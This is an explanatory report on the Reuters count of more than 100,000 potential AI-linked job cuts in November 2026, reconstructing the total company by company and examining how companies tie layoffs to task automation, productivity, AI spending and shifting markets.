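# The Reuters count of more than 100,000 potential job cuts linked to AI, November 2026

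## What Reuters reported and how its list grew

In November 2026 the international news agency Reuters compiled the plans of companies around the world and found more than 100,000 jobs facing potential cuts linked to artificial intelligence (AI), automation and restructuring. This report calls that total the Reuters count. A potential cut is a job that a company is planning or considering cutting, according to the company or to news reports, even if nobody has left yet. Some plans run for years, and a company that is only considering a cut may drop it.

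The word "linked" is also loose. A cut counts as AI-linked if the company, or press coverage of the company, connects it with AI, which is a weaker claim than saying AI caused it. The total also includes cuts tied to automation and restructuring.

Large companies were spending heavily on AI in 2026, and many were also cutting staff. Chapman (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* that the spending sometimes led to cuts because AI took over people's work, but in many cases because companies put money they once spent on workers into AI. In October alone, the British bank Barclays said it was looking to cut 5,000 jobs, and the American supermarket chain Kroger said it would lay off 3,000 corporate employees over three years.

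### Layoffs, attrition, gross and net

In a layoff, a company dismisses a worker because it is removing the job. A company can also shrink by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in 2026 that it would lay off about 8,000 workers, and Chapman cites a Bloomberg report that it would also leave about 6,000 other jobs unfilled. An unfilled vacancy is not quite attrition, since the job may never have had anyone in it, but job seekers lose an opening either way. News reports tend to call all of these cuts "layoffs", though companies that plan to have 3,000 fewer staff in three years often don't say how many people they will dismiss.

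The Reuters count measures gross job loss, which includes only the jobs that companies cut. Net job loss would subtract the jobs created over the same period, but Reuters did not count hiring, at the same companies or anywhere else. Most headline figures on job cuts are also gross. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly total for the United States. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the cuts that employers announced in November at 75,321 and gave hiring plans as a separate figure.

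IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026) compares layoffs that companies announced and tied to AI with the bank's estimate of jobs gained in building data centers. Subtracting the layoffs gives a net gain of 111,000 jobs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts announced cuts and the other estimates employment. New construction work for electricians also does little for programmers who have lost their jobs.

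### Where the entries come from

Reuters' *Factbox-Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI* (2026), which dates from February 25, 2026, is the best evidence of how Reuters gathers such plans. A factbox is a news agency's list of facts on one subject, which the agency reissues as it adds entries. Newspapers and financial websites reprint it, sometimes including the note to editors at the top about what has changed since the last edition.

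The first edition, as it stood on February 27, lists 15 cuts at 14 companies, with a short paragraph on each company that shows where the news came from. For ten of the cuts, the source was the company itself. Amazon, for example, confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts on January 28, and the chemical producer Dow said a day later that it would remove about 4,500 jobs. Reuters took three from other outlets: Bloomberg reported more than 1,000 cuts at Meta's Reality Labs unit, the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo 119 at the e-commerce company MercadoLibre, and The Australian 650 at the telecoms firm Telstra. Unnamed people told Reuters about the other two, up to 1,800 jobs in the travel insurance division of the German insurer Allianz and 775 at Nike. Reuters did not cite regulatory filings, though a few later entries include the sort of detail companies give investors. In May, for example,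 Reuters noted that the network equipment maker Cisco expected pre-tax charges of up to $1 billion from its cuts.

Two thirds of the entries come directly from the employer, which is decent sourcing for news. But the list is a poor basis for statistics, because Reuters added companies as they made news rather than asking a fixed set of companies about their plans. That method presumably favors big firms and firms whose managers like to talk about AI.

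Reuters also did not define what counts as AI-linked, though other trackers do. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a page of the technology layoffs site Layoffs.fyi, includes layoffs "that the company or press attributed to AI", whether the employer wanted to pay for AI investment, replace people or respond to a market that AI had disrupted. Most of the Reuters entries would fit a definition about that broad, but some would be hard to justify. Reuters lists the Polish media group Agora for a plan to lay off up to 166 people in a restructuring meant to improve its digital business, but the paragraph on Agora does not mention AI.

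The list also has omissions. Reuters started it at October 2025, the month Amazon said it would cut up to 14,000 corporate roles, and Reuters' coverage then linked the move to AI. Yet the only Amazon cuts listed in the editions from February to May were those from January. By October 2026 the list had a second Amazon entry, but it was for a later cut.

### Earlier tallies of cuts for any reason

Reuters was counting job cuts before it singled out those linked to AI. At the end of October 2025, Reuters' *Global firms slash jobs amid weak sentiment, AI push* (2025) put that month's cuts at more than 25,000 at American companies and more than 20,000 in Europe, where the food company Nestlé accounted for 16,000. Reuters left out 48,000 cuts at the delivery company UPS because that figure dated from the beginning of the year. Including them would have nearly tripled the American total. The period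 a cut is assigned to matters a good deal when a few very large employers account for most of a total.

That tally covered cuts made for any reason. The Daily Star's reprint of the story, *US companies announced over 25,000 job cuts this month*, reports that Nestlé and the retailer Target have new chief executives eager to restructure, and that the baby-clothes company Carter's is cutting 15% of its office jobs as it struggles with import tariffs. AI is one of several themes in the story, mostly because Amazon and Target were cutting office roles that seemed possible to automate.

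A month later, Reuters' *FACTBOX-US companies step up job cuts amid uncertain economy* (2025) again listed job cuts in general, in the format later used for the AI factbox. Its introduction attributed the cuts to cost savings in a difficult economy. The list included the computer maker HP, which planned to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs by its 2028 fiscal year as it adopted AI. In February the same plan appeared on the AI list. It fitted both subjects, so readers would have taken it as a sign of a weak economy or of AI's effect on jobs, depending on which list they saw.

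### From February to October 2026

The AI factbox more than doubled in length over seven months. The table counts entries, not companies, because Meta, Amazon and British American Tobacco each eventually had more than one. The third column compares each edition with the one in the row above.

| Edition | Entries | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | 15 | The original list |
| March 19 | 22 | HSBC, Mizuho and Danske Bank (banks), Block (payments), Atlassian (software), Proximus (telecoms), a third entry for Meta |
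| May 13 | 26 | Cisco (network equipment), Cloudflare (internet services), Snap (social media), Freshworks (software) |
| May 21 | 28 | Standard Chartered (bank), Intuit (financial software) |
| October 6 | 33 | Microsoft, FICO (credit scoring), DNB (bank), second entries for British American Tobacco and Amazon |

Reuters published other editions in between. When it reissued the list on March 19, its note to editors listed HSBC, Atlassian, Danske Bank and the new Meta entry as additions. Mizuho, Block and Proximus were also new since the February list but weren't in that note, so Reuters had presumably added them in an edition from late February or early March.

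The March edition also changed the list's format. The February edition listed the companies alphabetically, with a paragraph on each. In March Reuters replaced the paragraphs with a four-column table (company, month, number of jobs and brief notes), ranked from biggest to smallest. The table is much easier to scan and add up, but it omits the sources. The February edition attributed the Nike figure to one unnamed person and the Telstra figure to a newspaper. In the table, both look the same as the 16,000 cuts that Amazon had confirmed. HSBC's 20,000 jobs, then one of the least settled plans, ranked first, with the note that the bank "weighs deep job cuts".

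Reuters revised the introduction several times. In the first version, on February 25, it wrote that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs held AI responsible for 5,000 to 10,000 net job losses a month during 2025 in the most exposed American industries. The same sentence said that AI accounted for 7% of planned layoffs in January, which wrongly suggested that this figure also came from Goldman Sachs. By February 27 Reuters had credited the 7% to a Challenger survey and made clear that it referred to the United States. Both figures stayed in the introduction through May, when the January figure was four months old.

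Goldman's estimate is a net figure for some industries in one country, while the list below it counts gross job cuts worldwide. The two are easy to confuse because a year at Goldman's rate comes to between 60,000 and 120,000 jobs, a range that includes the November total. That overlap is a coincidence, and neither number is evidence for the other.

On May 21 Reuters began to give the starting point as "October 2025" instead of "October", a change that became necessary as the list approached a full year. The table still gives months without years, so by the October 6 edition, cuts at Meta's Superintelligence Labs from October 2025 and cuts at FICO from October 2026 were both dated "October".

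That October edition also had a new introduction, in which Reuters dropped Goldman and Challenger and opened with companies, from Microsoft to FICO, whose layoffs it described as deepening concerns that AI will upend established industries. Two reporters in Gdansk and one editor produced the February edition, while the October credits list three reporters in Gdansk, two more contributors and five editors.

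All 15 of the original cuts were still on the list in October, as was everything Reuters had added in March and May. The list is cumulative and its starting date is fixed, so the total almost inevitably rises as Reuters adds new plans. A growing total is therefore weak evidence that companies are cutting jobs faster. Testing that would require comparing the number of job cuts added each month.

Reuters did not always update old entries. Its March entry for Meta, in which the workforce "could shrink by 20%", was unchanged in October, although the company had said in April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10%. These layoffs had no separate entry. The number for British American Tobacco was still listed as "not specified" in the February entry after Reuters added a second entry in June with the figure of 5,500 jobs. The February entry does not affect a total because it has no number,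 but anyone adding up the table has to decide whether to count 20% of Meta's workforce, the 8,000, or nothing.

By October 6, the entries with a stated number already totaled roughly 95,000. The Barclays and Kroger plans, which became public later that month, would bring the total past 100,000. In the last week of November, reports also said that the German software company SAP was considering at least 10,000 more cuts. The News International's *SAP eyes 10,000 job cuts in AI-driven restructuring* (2026) traces these reports to Bloomberg and then to Reuters. The arithmetic and the shared subject suggest that the November total may well be the same list with some further entries, but Reuters may also have made a fresh count with a different set of companies.

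## Which companies make up the total

Most of the Reuters count can be rebuilt by adding up the 33 entries in the October 6 edition of Reuters' *Companies cutting jobs as investments shift toward AI* and including plans that became public later. This total is a reconstruction, because Reuters prints no total under the table and may have treated some entries differently in November.

Many of the numbers are approximate. The sum below counts "up to 5,000" as 5,000, and both "more than 4,000" and "fewer than 4,000" as 4,000. It keeps the range that the computer maker HP gave. Four entries have no job number, so they add nothing to the sum.

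| Company | Announced | Jobs | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC (bank) | March 2026 | 20,000 | Under consideration |
| Amazon (online retail, cloud) | January 2026 | 16,000 | Corporate jobs |
| Standard Chartered (bank) | May 2026 | 7,000 | "More than"; over 4 years |
| British American Tobacco | June 2026 | 5,500 | Another 3,500 roles go to third parties |
| Mizuho (bank) | February 2026 | 5,000 | "Up to"; over 10 years |
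| Microsoft | July 2026 | 4,800 | Commercial and Xbox businesses |
| Dow (chemicals) | January 2026 | 4,500 | |
| HP (computers) | November 2025 | 4,000–6,000 | By the end of 2028 |
| Block (payments) | February 2026 | 4,000 | "More than" |
| Cisco (network equipment) | May 2026 | 4,000 | "Fewer than" |
| Intuit (financial software) | May 2026 | 3,000 | "About" |
| SEB (cookware) | February 2026 | 2,100 | "Up to"; by the end of 2027 |
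| WiseTech (logistics software) | February 2026 | 2,000 | |
| Allianz (insurance) | November 2025 | 1,800 | "Up to"; travel insurance |
| Atlassian (software) | March 2026 | 1,600 | |
| 14 smaller entries | | 9,500 | |
| **Sum on October 6** | | **94,800–96,800** | |
| Barclays (bank) | October 2026 | 5,000 | |
| Kroger (supermarkets) | October 2026 | 3,000 | Over 3 years |
| **Sum at the end of October** | | **102,800–104,800** | |
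| SAP (software) | November 2026 | 10,000 | "At least"; press reports |
| **Sum with SAP** | | **112,800–114,800** | |

The smaller entries are Proximus (1,200), Cloudflare (1,100), Meta's Reality Labs, Snap and the design software company Autodesk (1,000 each), Nike (775), Telstra (650), Meta's Superintelligence Labs (600), FICO (570), Freshworks (500), Danske Bank (420), DNB (400), Agora (166) and MercadoLibre (119). The list includes five banks, but SEB is a French manufacturer, not the Swedish bank with the same name, according to Reuters' *Global Companies Cutting Jobs to Invest in AI* (2026).

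Adding up the figures as stated probably gives a total that is a little too high. The figures for Mizuho, SEB, Allianz, Agora and Cisco are maximums and total about 13,000 jobs. Those for Standard Chartered, Block, Cloudflare and Reality Labs are minimums and also total about 13,000. But "more than 7,000" rarely means many more than 7,000, while a bank that plans to cut "up to 5,000" jobs over ten years could cut far fewer.

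The same method gives 83,530 to 85,530 for Reuters' May 21 edition, which had 28 entries. The sum grew by 11,270 in four and a half months, and British American Tobacco and Microsoft account for 10,300 of that increase.

Barclays and Kroger then bring the sum to just over 100,000. It is less clear whether the Reuters count includes SAP, because "more than 100,000" is true either way. The SAP cuts, which Bloomberg reported on November 26, would affect at least 9% of the company's staff, according to trend.at's *SAP plant Jobabbau von 10 Prozent weltweit* (2026). A journalist with a total near 114,000 with SAP included would probably have written "more than 110,000", which is weak evidence that Reuters finished its count before the SAP news or left it out. SAP also removed about 10,000 roles in a 2024 overhaul, according to Dina (2026), in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000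 job cuts loom*, but those don't belong in the total because the list starts in October 2025.

### How much depends on a few entries

HSBC and Amazon account for 36,000 jobs, over a third of the sum whether or not Barclays and Kroger are included. The five largest entries on the October 6 list account for more than half of its jobs. The 14 smallest make up nearly half of the entries with a number but only a tenth of the jobs. Including or excluding HSBC therefore changes the sum by 20,000, while omitting a cut of 400 jobs at a Norwegian bank would hardly change it.

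Whether and when the total passes 100,000 also depends on how individual companies are counted. With HP's lower figure, the total at the end of October is 102,800, and removing any one of the 13 largest entries would bring it below 100,000. The smallest of those entries are Intuit and Kroger, with 3,000 each. Other choices would put the total above 100,000 earlier. British American Tobacco plans to hand 3,500 roles to outside companies in addition to its 5,500 cuts. If those roles count and HP cuts 6,000 jobs, the October 6 list already totals 100,300 without Barclays or Kroger. The outsourced roles could reasonably be included or left out, because the employees may lose their jobs at British American Tobacco but people elsewhere will still do the work, at least at first.

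Large employers dominate the total even when they are cutting a small share of their staff. Kroger's 3,000 job cuts are less than 1% of a workforce that Chapman puts at 409,000. Microsoft's 4,800 are 2.1% of its staff, and Barclays' 5,000 are about 5%. Block is cutting nearly half its workforce and WiseTech a third, but they add only 4,000 and 2,000 jobs to the total. The share is more useful than the number of cuts to someone who works at one of these companies. Ranking by share would put Block and WiseTech at the top and HSBC, with about 10%, well down the list.

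The Reuters total also combines cuts that take weeks with cuts that take years. Five entries on the October 6 list have stated schedules of more than a year: Standard Chartered, HP, Mizuho, SEB and Proximus, whose plan runs to 2030. Together they account for between 19,300 and 21,300 jobs, about a fifth of the total. Including Kroger's three-year plan raises that share slightly. Mizuho's 5,000 cuts, spread evenly over ten years, would be 500 a year, but they count as much toward the total as the 5,000 at Barclays. Other companies may also have long schedules that the table doesn't mention, since its notes are only a few words each.

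### When companies announced the cuts

Sorting the entries by month of announcement shows the pace of cuts better than the growth of the list does. The first row uses HP's range, and the last row includes Barclays and Kroger but not SAP.

| Period | Jobs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 6,566–8,566 |
| January–March 2026 | 60,364 |
| April–June 2026 | 22,100 |
| July–September 2026 | 4,800 |
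| October 2026 | 8,970 |

Nearly 60% of the potential job cuts date from the first three months of 2026, and the pace then dropped sharply. This suggests that AI-linked cuts were not accelerating through the year, even as the total climbed toward 100,000.

The quarterly figures are rough. Without HSBC, the peak would be 40,364, and adding the 8,000 layoffs Meta announced in April would raise the second-quarter figure to 30,100. Reuters launched the list in February, when editors were presumably looking hard for examples, and they may have looked less hard in August. October's total was high again, and SAP's cuts alone would make November's higher.

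### Industries and countries

The industry breakdown below uses the sum at the end of October. It counts Amazon and MercadoLibre as technology companies, along with Block and FICO, which sell financial services or software but are not banks.

| Industry | Entries with a number | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and online retail | 16 | 45,289–47,289 | about 45% |
| Banks and insurers | 7 | 39,620 | about 38% |
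| Manufacturers and supermarkets | 5 | 15,875 | about 15% |
| Telecoms and media | 3 | 2,016 | about 2% |

Finance has a larger share of the total than most discussion of AI layoffs would suggest, but HSBC accounts for half of that share. Technology has more than twice as many entries as finance, and none except Amazon exceeds 6,000 jobs. Moving Amazon into retail, where much of its workforce is, would make finance the largest sector. Adding SAP to the count would instead raise technology to about half of the new total.

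The list has no hospitals, schools, hotels, builders or government bodies, although these industries employ a lot of people. It also has no call centers or other outsourcing firms, although companies often mention customer service as work that AI can do. The omissions reflect which employers get into business news as well as where AI is in use. A small accounting firm that decides not to replace two clerks who leave would not appear on such a list.

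About half of the jobs are at companies based in the United States. Three British banks, HSBC, Standard Chartered and Barclays, account for another 30%. These shares are based on where the companies have their headquarters, and the table doesn't give the locations of the jobs. HSBC and Standard Chartered both do much of their business in Asia, so their cuts could fall mostly outside Britain.

### What the sum leaves out

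The most important missing number is Meta's, because its March entry gives a percentage, which can't be added to job counts. Meta's 8,000 layoffs were about 10% of its staff, so the 20% in that entry would be around 16,000 jobs, as many as Amazon's. But the entry is near the bottom of the table, between DNB with 400 jobs and Pinterest.

The lower figure looks closer to what happened. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) cites data from TradingPlatforms, a website that compares online brokers, putting Meta's AI-linked cuts in 2026 at 10,400 over several rounds. That is roughly the 8,000 plus the 1,000 at Reality Labs and some smaller cuts. Pinterest, the other company with only a percentage, planned to cut under 15% of its staff, or several hundred people.

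The list leaves out Amazon's October 2025 cuts of up to 14,000 jobs. According to a roundup on the digital newsstand Magzter, Reuters had first reported a plan to cut as many as 30,000 Amazon employees. The October and January rounds add up to 30,000, so by counting only the January round, the list includes just over half of what appears to have been one program. Including the October round would make Amazon the largest entry, well ahead of HSBC. The list also has a July entry for cuts in Amazon's artificial general intelligence group, but without a number.

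Oracle, the database and cloud computing company, is not on the list. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), also drawing on TradingPlatforms, says Oracle cut 25,254 jobs between January and early August, more than any other company. (A lakh is 100,000.) Compare the Cloud gives 25,754, and one of the two figures may be a typing error. Either figure would put Oracle above HSBC's entry, and TradingPlatforms treats these cuts as already made. Oracle made them over multiple rounds, so it may never have announced a single total for Reuters to list.

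TradingPlatforms also ties 15,000 cuts to AI at the IT services company Cognizant, which Reuters doesn't list either. It tracks layoff announcements and the notices that American employers must file before large layoffs, and it counts a "strategic AI pivot" as a link to AI. That is a generous test, since a company the size of Oracle changes strategy for many reasons. The TradingPlatforms figures for Oracle and Cognizant are best read as upper estimates.

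Several smaller omissions are harder to explain by Reuters' method. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is cutting about 14% of its staff, and its chief executive wrote publicly that AI was part of the reason. Coinbase was not on the list in October, although its cuts have a clearer link to AI than those of several companies that were. The October list also left out Monday.com, an Israeli software maker that announced about 620 cuts in July, around 20% of its staff, as it reorganized around an AI product. Chapman also mentions the German bank Commerzbank, and the Magzter roundup includes IBM, which announced thousands of cuts in November 2025 without giving an exact figure.

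Other omissions from the Reuters list make sense. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) lists Dell, Oracle and Amazon among the year's biggest tech cuts, but it covers layoffs for any reason, so Dell may not belong on a list about AI. Microsoft planned to offer voluntary buyouts to about 8,750 American employees in May. Reuters lists only the company's 4,800 job cuts from July, and adding the buyouts would count everyone offered one as having left.

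### A strict count and a broad count

A strict but reasonable rule would count a cut only if the company had confirmed it, the plan had no stated horizon of more than a year, and the entry gave some connection with AI or automation. To show how far this rule could move the total, the table starts from the sum at the end of October, with HP counted at 4,000, and removes every cut that fails any of these conditions.

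| Strict rule | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Sum at the end of October | 102,800 |
| HSBC, which is only weighing its cuts | −20,000 |
| Allianz, Reality Labs, Nike, Telstra and MercadoLibre | −4,344 |
| Standard Chartered, HP, Mizuho, Kroger, SEB and Proximus | −22,300 |
| Microsoft, Cisco and Agora | −8,966 |
| **Strict total** | **47,190** |

The third row contains the figures that Reuters took from other news outlets or unnamed people in February. Entries added after the February edition don't list sources, so the strict total treats all of them except HSBC's as adequately sourced. The strict total only removes entries, so it leaves out Meta's 8,000 layoffs, which would pass the test. Adding them gives about 55,000. Microsoft, Cisco and Agora fail because their entries mention neither AI nor automation, though such short notes may omit a connection that the company made.

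A broad rule would count every cut since October 2025 that a company, a news report or a tracker has linked to AI, whether or not the plan is final. It would also include jobs that move to contractors.

| Broad rule | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Sum at the end of October | 102,800 |
| SAP | +10,000 |
| British American Tobacco's roles for third parties | +3,500 |
| Meta's layoffs announced in April | +8,000 |
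| Amazon's cuts of October 2025 | +14,000 |
| Oracle | +25,254 |
| Cognizant | +15,000 |
| Monday.com | +620 |
| **Broad total** | **179,174** |

Even this total is incomplete, because it omits Coinbase, Pinterest, Commerzbank and IBM, for which no job number is available. More than half of the additions come from Oracle and Cognizant, and both figures come from a single tracker with a loose test. Without those two companies, the total is about 139,000.

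The broad total is nearly four times the strict one, and the Reuters count lies between them. Finance also seems less affected under the strict rule, with banks and insurers accounting for 12% of the job cuts, compared with about 38% in the reconstruction. Technology companies account for 66% under the strict rule. Most of the cuts in finance are at HSBC, which has not settled its plan, or at Standard Chartered and Mizuho, which are spreading theirs over four and ten years respectively. Most of the cuts in technology are at companies that announced a definite number without a long schedule.

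## What companies mean when they link cuts to AI

Reuters lists both Microsoft and the payments company Block. Microsoft's 4,800 job cuts fail the strict test because Reuters doesn't mention AI in its entry for them. Microsoft did mention AI when it announced the cuts in July, but mainly to say that the jobs were "not being replaced by AI", according to People Matters' *Microsoft to Oracle* (2026), a roundup of technology layoffs based on TechCrunch's reporting. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, said nearly the opposite about his company's cuts in February.

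AI can lead to a job cut in four ways. Software can take over a task that people used to do. AI tools can make each worker faster, so the company needs fewer workers. A company can cut its wage bill to pay for chips, data centers and AI specialists, without changing the work itself. Or AI can change what customers want to buy, so the company needs different or fewer people.

A job taken over by software probably won't come back unless the software works less well than expected. If a company is only cutting jobs to free up money, the work still exists, and somebody has to take it over or drop it. Most companies mention more than one of these reasons, and few say how many jobs each one accounts for. Some have given no reason yet, including HSBC, which is still considering its cuts. The cases below are sorted by the reasons companies gave, which may not be the true ones.

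### Software takes over a task

Customer service is the usual example. A company has a chatbot or an AI agent (software that can carry out multi-step tasks on its own) respond to customers first. The software handles the simple requests, so fewer reach a person. The company then needs fewer support staff, and it either lays people off or stops replacing those who leave.

The business software company Salesforce has described most of these steps in public. It sells an AI agent product, Agentforce, and uses it for its own customer support. People Matters reports that Salesforce told Fortune its support teams were handling fewer cases as a result, so it had less need to refill support engineering jobs. Salesforce had already cut about 4,000 customer support roles, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company needed fewer people for certain tasks because of AI agents.

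Salesforce, which isn't on the Reuters list, laid off fewer than 1,000 people in February 2026 from marketing, product management, data analytics and the unit behind Agentforce, its AI agent product. Someone who saw a headline about AI and layoffs at Salesforce could easily assume that Agentforce had taken over their work.

Allianz is the closest match on the list, with up to 1,800 potential cuts in its travel insurance division. Travel insurers get a lot of similar questions, such as whether a policy covers a canceled flight or how to claim for a lost suitcase, and software can now answer many of them. All 1,800 cuts would be less than 2% of the reconstructed total at the end of October.

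At IBM, AI agents have replaced around 200 human resources positions, according to People Matters. The company cut between 3,000 and 9,000 American jobs from late 2025 into 2026, so those 200 positions would be at most about 7% of the cuts. An IBM spokesperson described the earlier restructuring as routine. Bloomberg has reported that IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States for AI and hybrid cloud roles.

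Direct replacement is rare, perhaps partly because most jobs consist of several tasks. Suppose software takes on a third of the work that each of 90 people does. Everyone still has work to do, so the company can cut 30 people only after moving their remaining work to the other 60. The cut then looks much like one that follows from higher productivity.

### Each worker produces more

In this case people keep doing the work, but AI tools let them do it faster. Whether the company needs fewer people depends on how much work there is. If output per worker rises by a fraction *g* and the amount of work stays the same, the company can cut a fraction *g*/(1 + *g*) of its staff. For example, a 25% gain would allow it to cut 20%. If customers also want 25% more work done, it needs as many people as before.

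A company that attributes job cuts to productivity is claiming that its employees have become faster. It is also claiming, though executives seldom say so, that it doesn't want to use all of the extra output.

If a company cuts a share *c* of its staff, each remaining worker must produce a fraction *c*/(1 − *c*) more to keep total output the same. The table applies this formula to companies that linked their cuts at least partly to AI, mostly by citing productivity.

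| Company | Share of staff cut | Extra output needed per remaining worker |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 5% | 5% |
| Coinbase | 14% | 16% |
| Standard Chartered (back office) | 15% | 18% |
| Snap | 16% | 19% |
| Cloudflare | 20% | 25% |
| Block | 40% | 67% |

Block is the extreme case, having gone from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. To match its earlier output, the remaining employees would have to produce at least two thirds more on average, though Block may have stopped doing some of the work. Dorsey told shareholders that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". He also credited a flatter organization, and predicted that many other companies would make similar changes within a year.

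Standard Chartered's plan is much less demanding. The bank wants to cut more than 7,000 jobs in corporate functions by 2030 (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs*), which Chapman puts at more than 15% of back-office employees. If 15% of them left, the rest would have to produce about 18% more to do the same work. Over four years, that is about 4% a year, which a bank could plausibly get from ordinary software. Standard Chartered said it was "scaling practical uses of automation, advanced analytics and artificial intelligence", listing AI after two older technologies.

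Coinbase made a bolder claim about productivity but a smaller cut. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that engineers were using AI to finish in days what once took a team weeks. If that were typical, each engineer would be several times as productive, and the company could cut far more than the 700 people, or 14% of its staff, that it announced in May. Either the example isn't typical, or Coinbase wants most of the extra output. The company also mentioned volatile markets and reduced its management to five layers below the top two executives.

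Companies also differ on which workers they no longer need. Barclays says it needs fewer software developers. At Cloudflare, which cut about 1,100 jobs, chief executive Matthew Prince said most of those leaving were "measurers", a group that includes middle managers and people in finance, legal and internal auditing. AI coding tools presumably help developers at both companies equally. But Cloudflare's revenue had grown 34% in a year, and a company growing that fast can use the extra engineering work, while a bank at the end of a long cost-cutting program may not want it.

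PayPal expects to shed about 20% of its workforce, more than 4,500 people, over two to three years. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told investors that the company would adopt AI aggressively in software development. PayPal also plans to use AI in customer service, operations and risk management. PayPal was not on the Reuters list in October, although its plan is as large as Dow's.

### Wages pay for chips and data centers

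A company can cut jobs because of AI without using AI to do any of the work. It may decide to spend much more on chips, data centers and specialists while its investors still expect good profits. Payroll is one of the few large costs that managers can reduce within months, so they cut the teams that matter least to the new plan, even if no AI system can do those teams' work.

Meta, which laid off 8,000 people in May, is the clearest case. Chapman reports that Meta cited efficiency and making room for new investments. It had already warned investors that its expenses could reach $169 billion in 2026, mostly because of infrastructure and pay, particularly for AI experts. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended the layoffs to staff by saying that "success isn't a given" when companies are competing to build the best AI.

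Meta also moved around 7,000 employees into AI-focused roles, almost as many as it laid off. People Matters reports that many of those moved were unhappy about it. Because they kept their jobs, they don't appear in any count of job cuts.

The layoffs can pay for only a small part of Meta's AI spending. Assuming each of the 8,000 people cost the company $400,000 a year, which is probably high, the savings would be $3.2 billion, or less than 2% of $169 billion. The layoffs may still make sense as a way to limit the growth in costs, or to show investors that Meta is trying to do so.

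Several other companies describe a similar shift of resources. Pinterest told investors that it would move resources to AI-focused roles. Intuit is cutting about 3,000 people, or 17% of its staff, and putting more resources into AI, though its chief executive also spoke of a simpler organization. Snap explained its 1,000 cuts to investors by saying that it would "reallocate resources toward our highest-priority initiatives" and that AI was already helping small teams get more done.

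Cisco described its cuts of nearly 4,000 jobs, about 5% of its staff, as a shift of resources toward silicon, optics, cybersecurity and AI. Its finance chief, Mark Patterson, said the cuts were not primarily about saving money. Reuters' brief note on Cisco omits the link to AI. Using the company's statement instead would put Cisco back in the strict total, raising that total to about 51,000.

This explanation probably applies to Microsoft, although the company hasn't said so directly. Its statement that AI was not replacing the 4,800 jobs rules out only direct replacement, and in the same announcement it acknowledged that AI was automating many everyday tasks. Earlier in the year, finance chief Amy Hood had said that the number of employees would keep falling while AI investment grew. The voluntary buyouts that Microsoft offered in the spring also fit this explanation better than they fit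 automation. Buyouts are a reasonable way to lower the wage bill, but a company that wanted to eliminate particular tasks would be unlikely to let employees decide who leaves.

**Amazon is a poorer fit.** It said its cuts in October 2025 and January 2026 were meant to reduce management layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy, none of which involves AI. The link to AI comes mostly from June 2025, when chief executive Andy Jassy predicted that generative AI and AI agents would eventually shrink the corporate workforce because some roles would need fewer people. That was a forecast about productivity. Amazon also spends heavily on AI, but doing so in the same year as it cuts jobs doesn't show that the cuts pay for the spending. Chapman's roundup of layoffs tied to AI spending doesn't include Amazon. More than 15% of the reconstructed Reuters total therefore depends on a link that Amazon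 did not make when it announced the cuts.

Oracle also spends heavily on data centers, but in a regulatory filing in June it said that its use of AI had led to workforce reductions and could lead to more. It reported 21,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, a fall of 13%. That figure reflects hiring and voluntary departures as well as cuts, which may explain why it is lower than the roughly 25,000 cuts TradingPlatforms counted, though the periods also differ.

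### AI changes what the company sells

Some companies cut jobs because AI has changed their market. Customers may start to expect AI features, or they may find that a general chatbot does what they used to pay for. The company then redesigns its products and needs some skills less and others more. It may lay off people in one team and hire in another, so in these cases gross job loss can be a particularly poor guide to net loss.

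Atlassian, which makes software that teams use to plan and track their work, announced about 1,600 cuts in March, or 10% of its staff. It wants to focus more on AI and on sales to large companies. Chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes said Atlassian didn't take the view that AI replaces people, but that AI does change the skills a company needs and the number of roles it needs in certain functions. The second statement undercuts much of the first, because employees can still lose their jobs when AI reduces the number of people a team needs.

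GitLab, a platform where programmers store and work on code, is cutting around 350 jobs, about 14% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Bill Staples, said that AI agents were pushing its systems to their limits and that the company needed a "generational rebuild" of its infrastructure. Customers now use the product differently, and serving them requires a different kind of spending, but AI has hardly driven them away, since GitLab's revenue grew 23% in a year. GitLab could also be grouped with Meta, because it is moving money from staff to AI infrastructure.

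General Motors cut 500 to 600 jobs, mostly in its information technology teams in Texas and Michigan. A person familiar with the decision said AI was one reason but not the only one. GM still had around 80 open IT positions after the cuts, some of them in AI and autonomous vehicles. If it fills them all, it will hire roughly one person for every seven jobs it cut, probably people with different skills from those who left.

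The cuts at Autodesk (1,000) and WiseTech (2,000) are harder to classify. Autodesk sells design software and WiseTech sells logistics software, and AI could improve these products or make customers less dependent on them. But AI may also have made the companies' many programmers faster, and both companies may want to free up money for AI development. Reuters' October table has only a few words on each company, too little to tell which explanation applies. WiseTech's cut is a third of its staff, so the remaining employees would have to produce 50% more per person to do the same amount of work. That seems like a lot to expect from AI tools alone, so the company may also plan to do less of some kinds of work.

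None of these companies said it was cutting jobs because customers had left for AI products. A company with shareholders has good reason to avoid saying so, because they would much rather hear that its staff are more productive than that its product is becoming obsolete. Company statements therefore probably understate how often lost business leads to job cuts.

### Beyond technology and banking

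Kroger's 3,000 job cuts amount to less than 1% of the supermarket chain's workforce but about 37% of its 8,200 corporate employees, according to Stan (2026), in *Kroger AI push*. Chief executive Greg Foran told staff on October 12 that Kroger had "more layers, more handoffs and more overhead than we need". He also cited technology as a reason, saying it "is reshaping what's possible", but did not say how many roles AI would replace.

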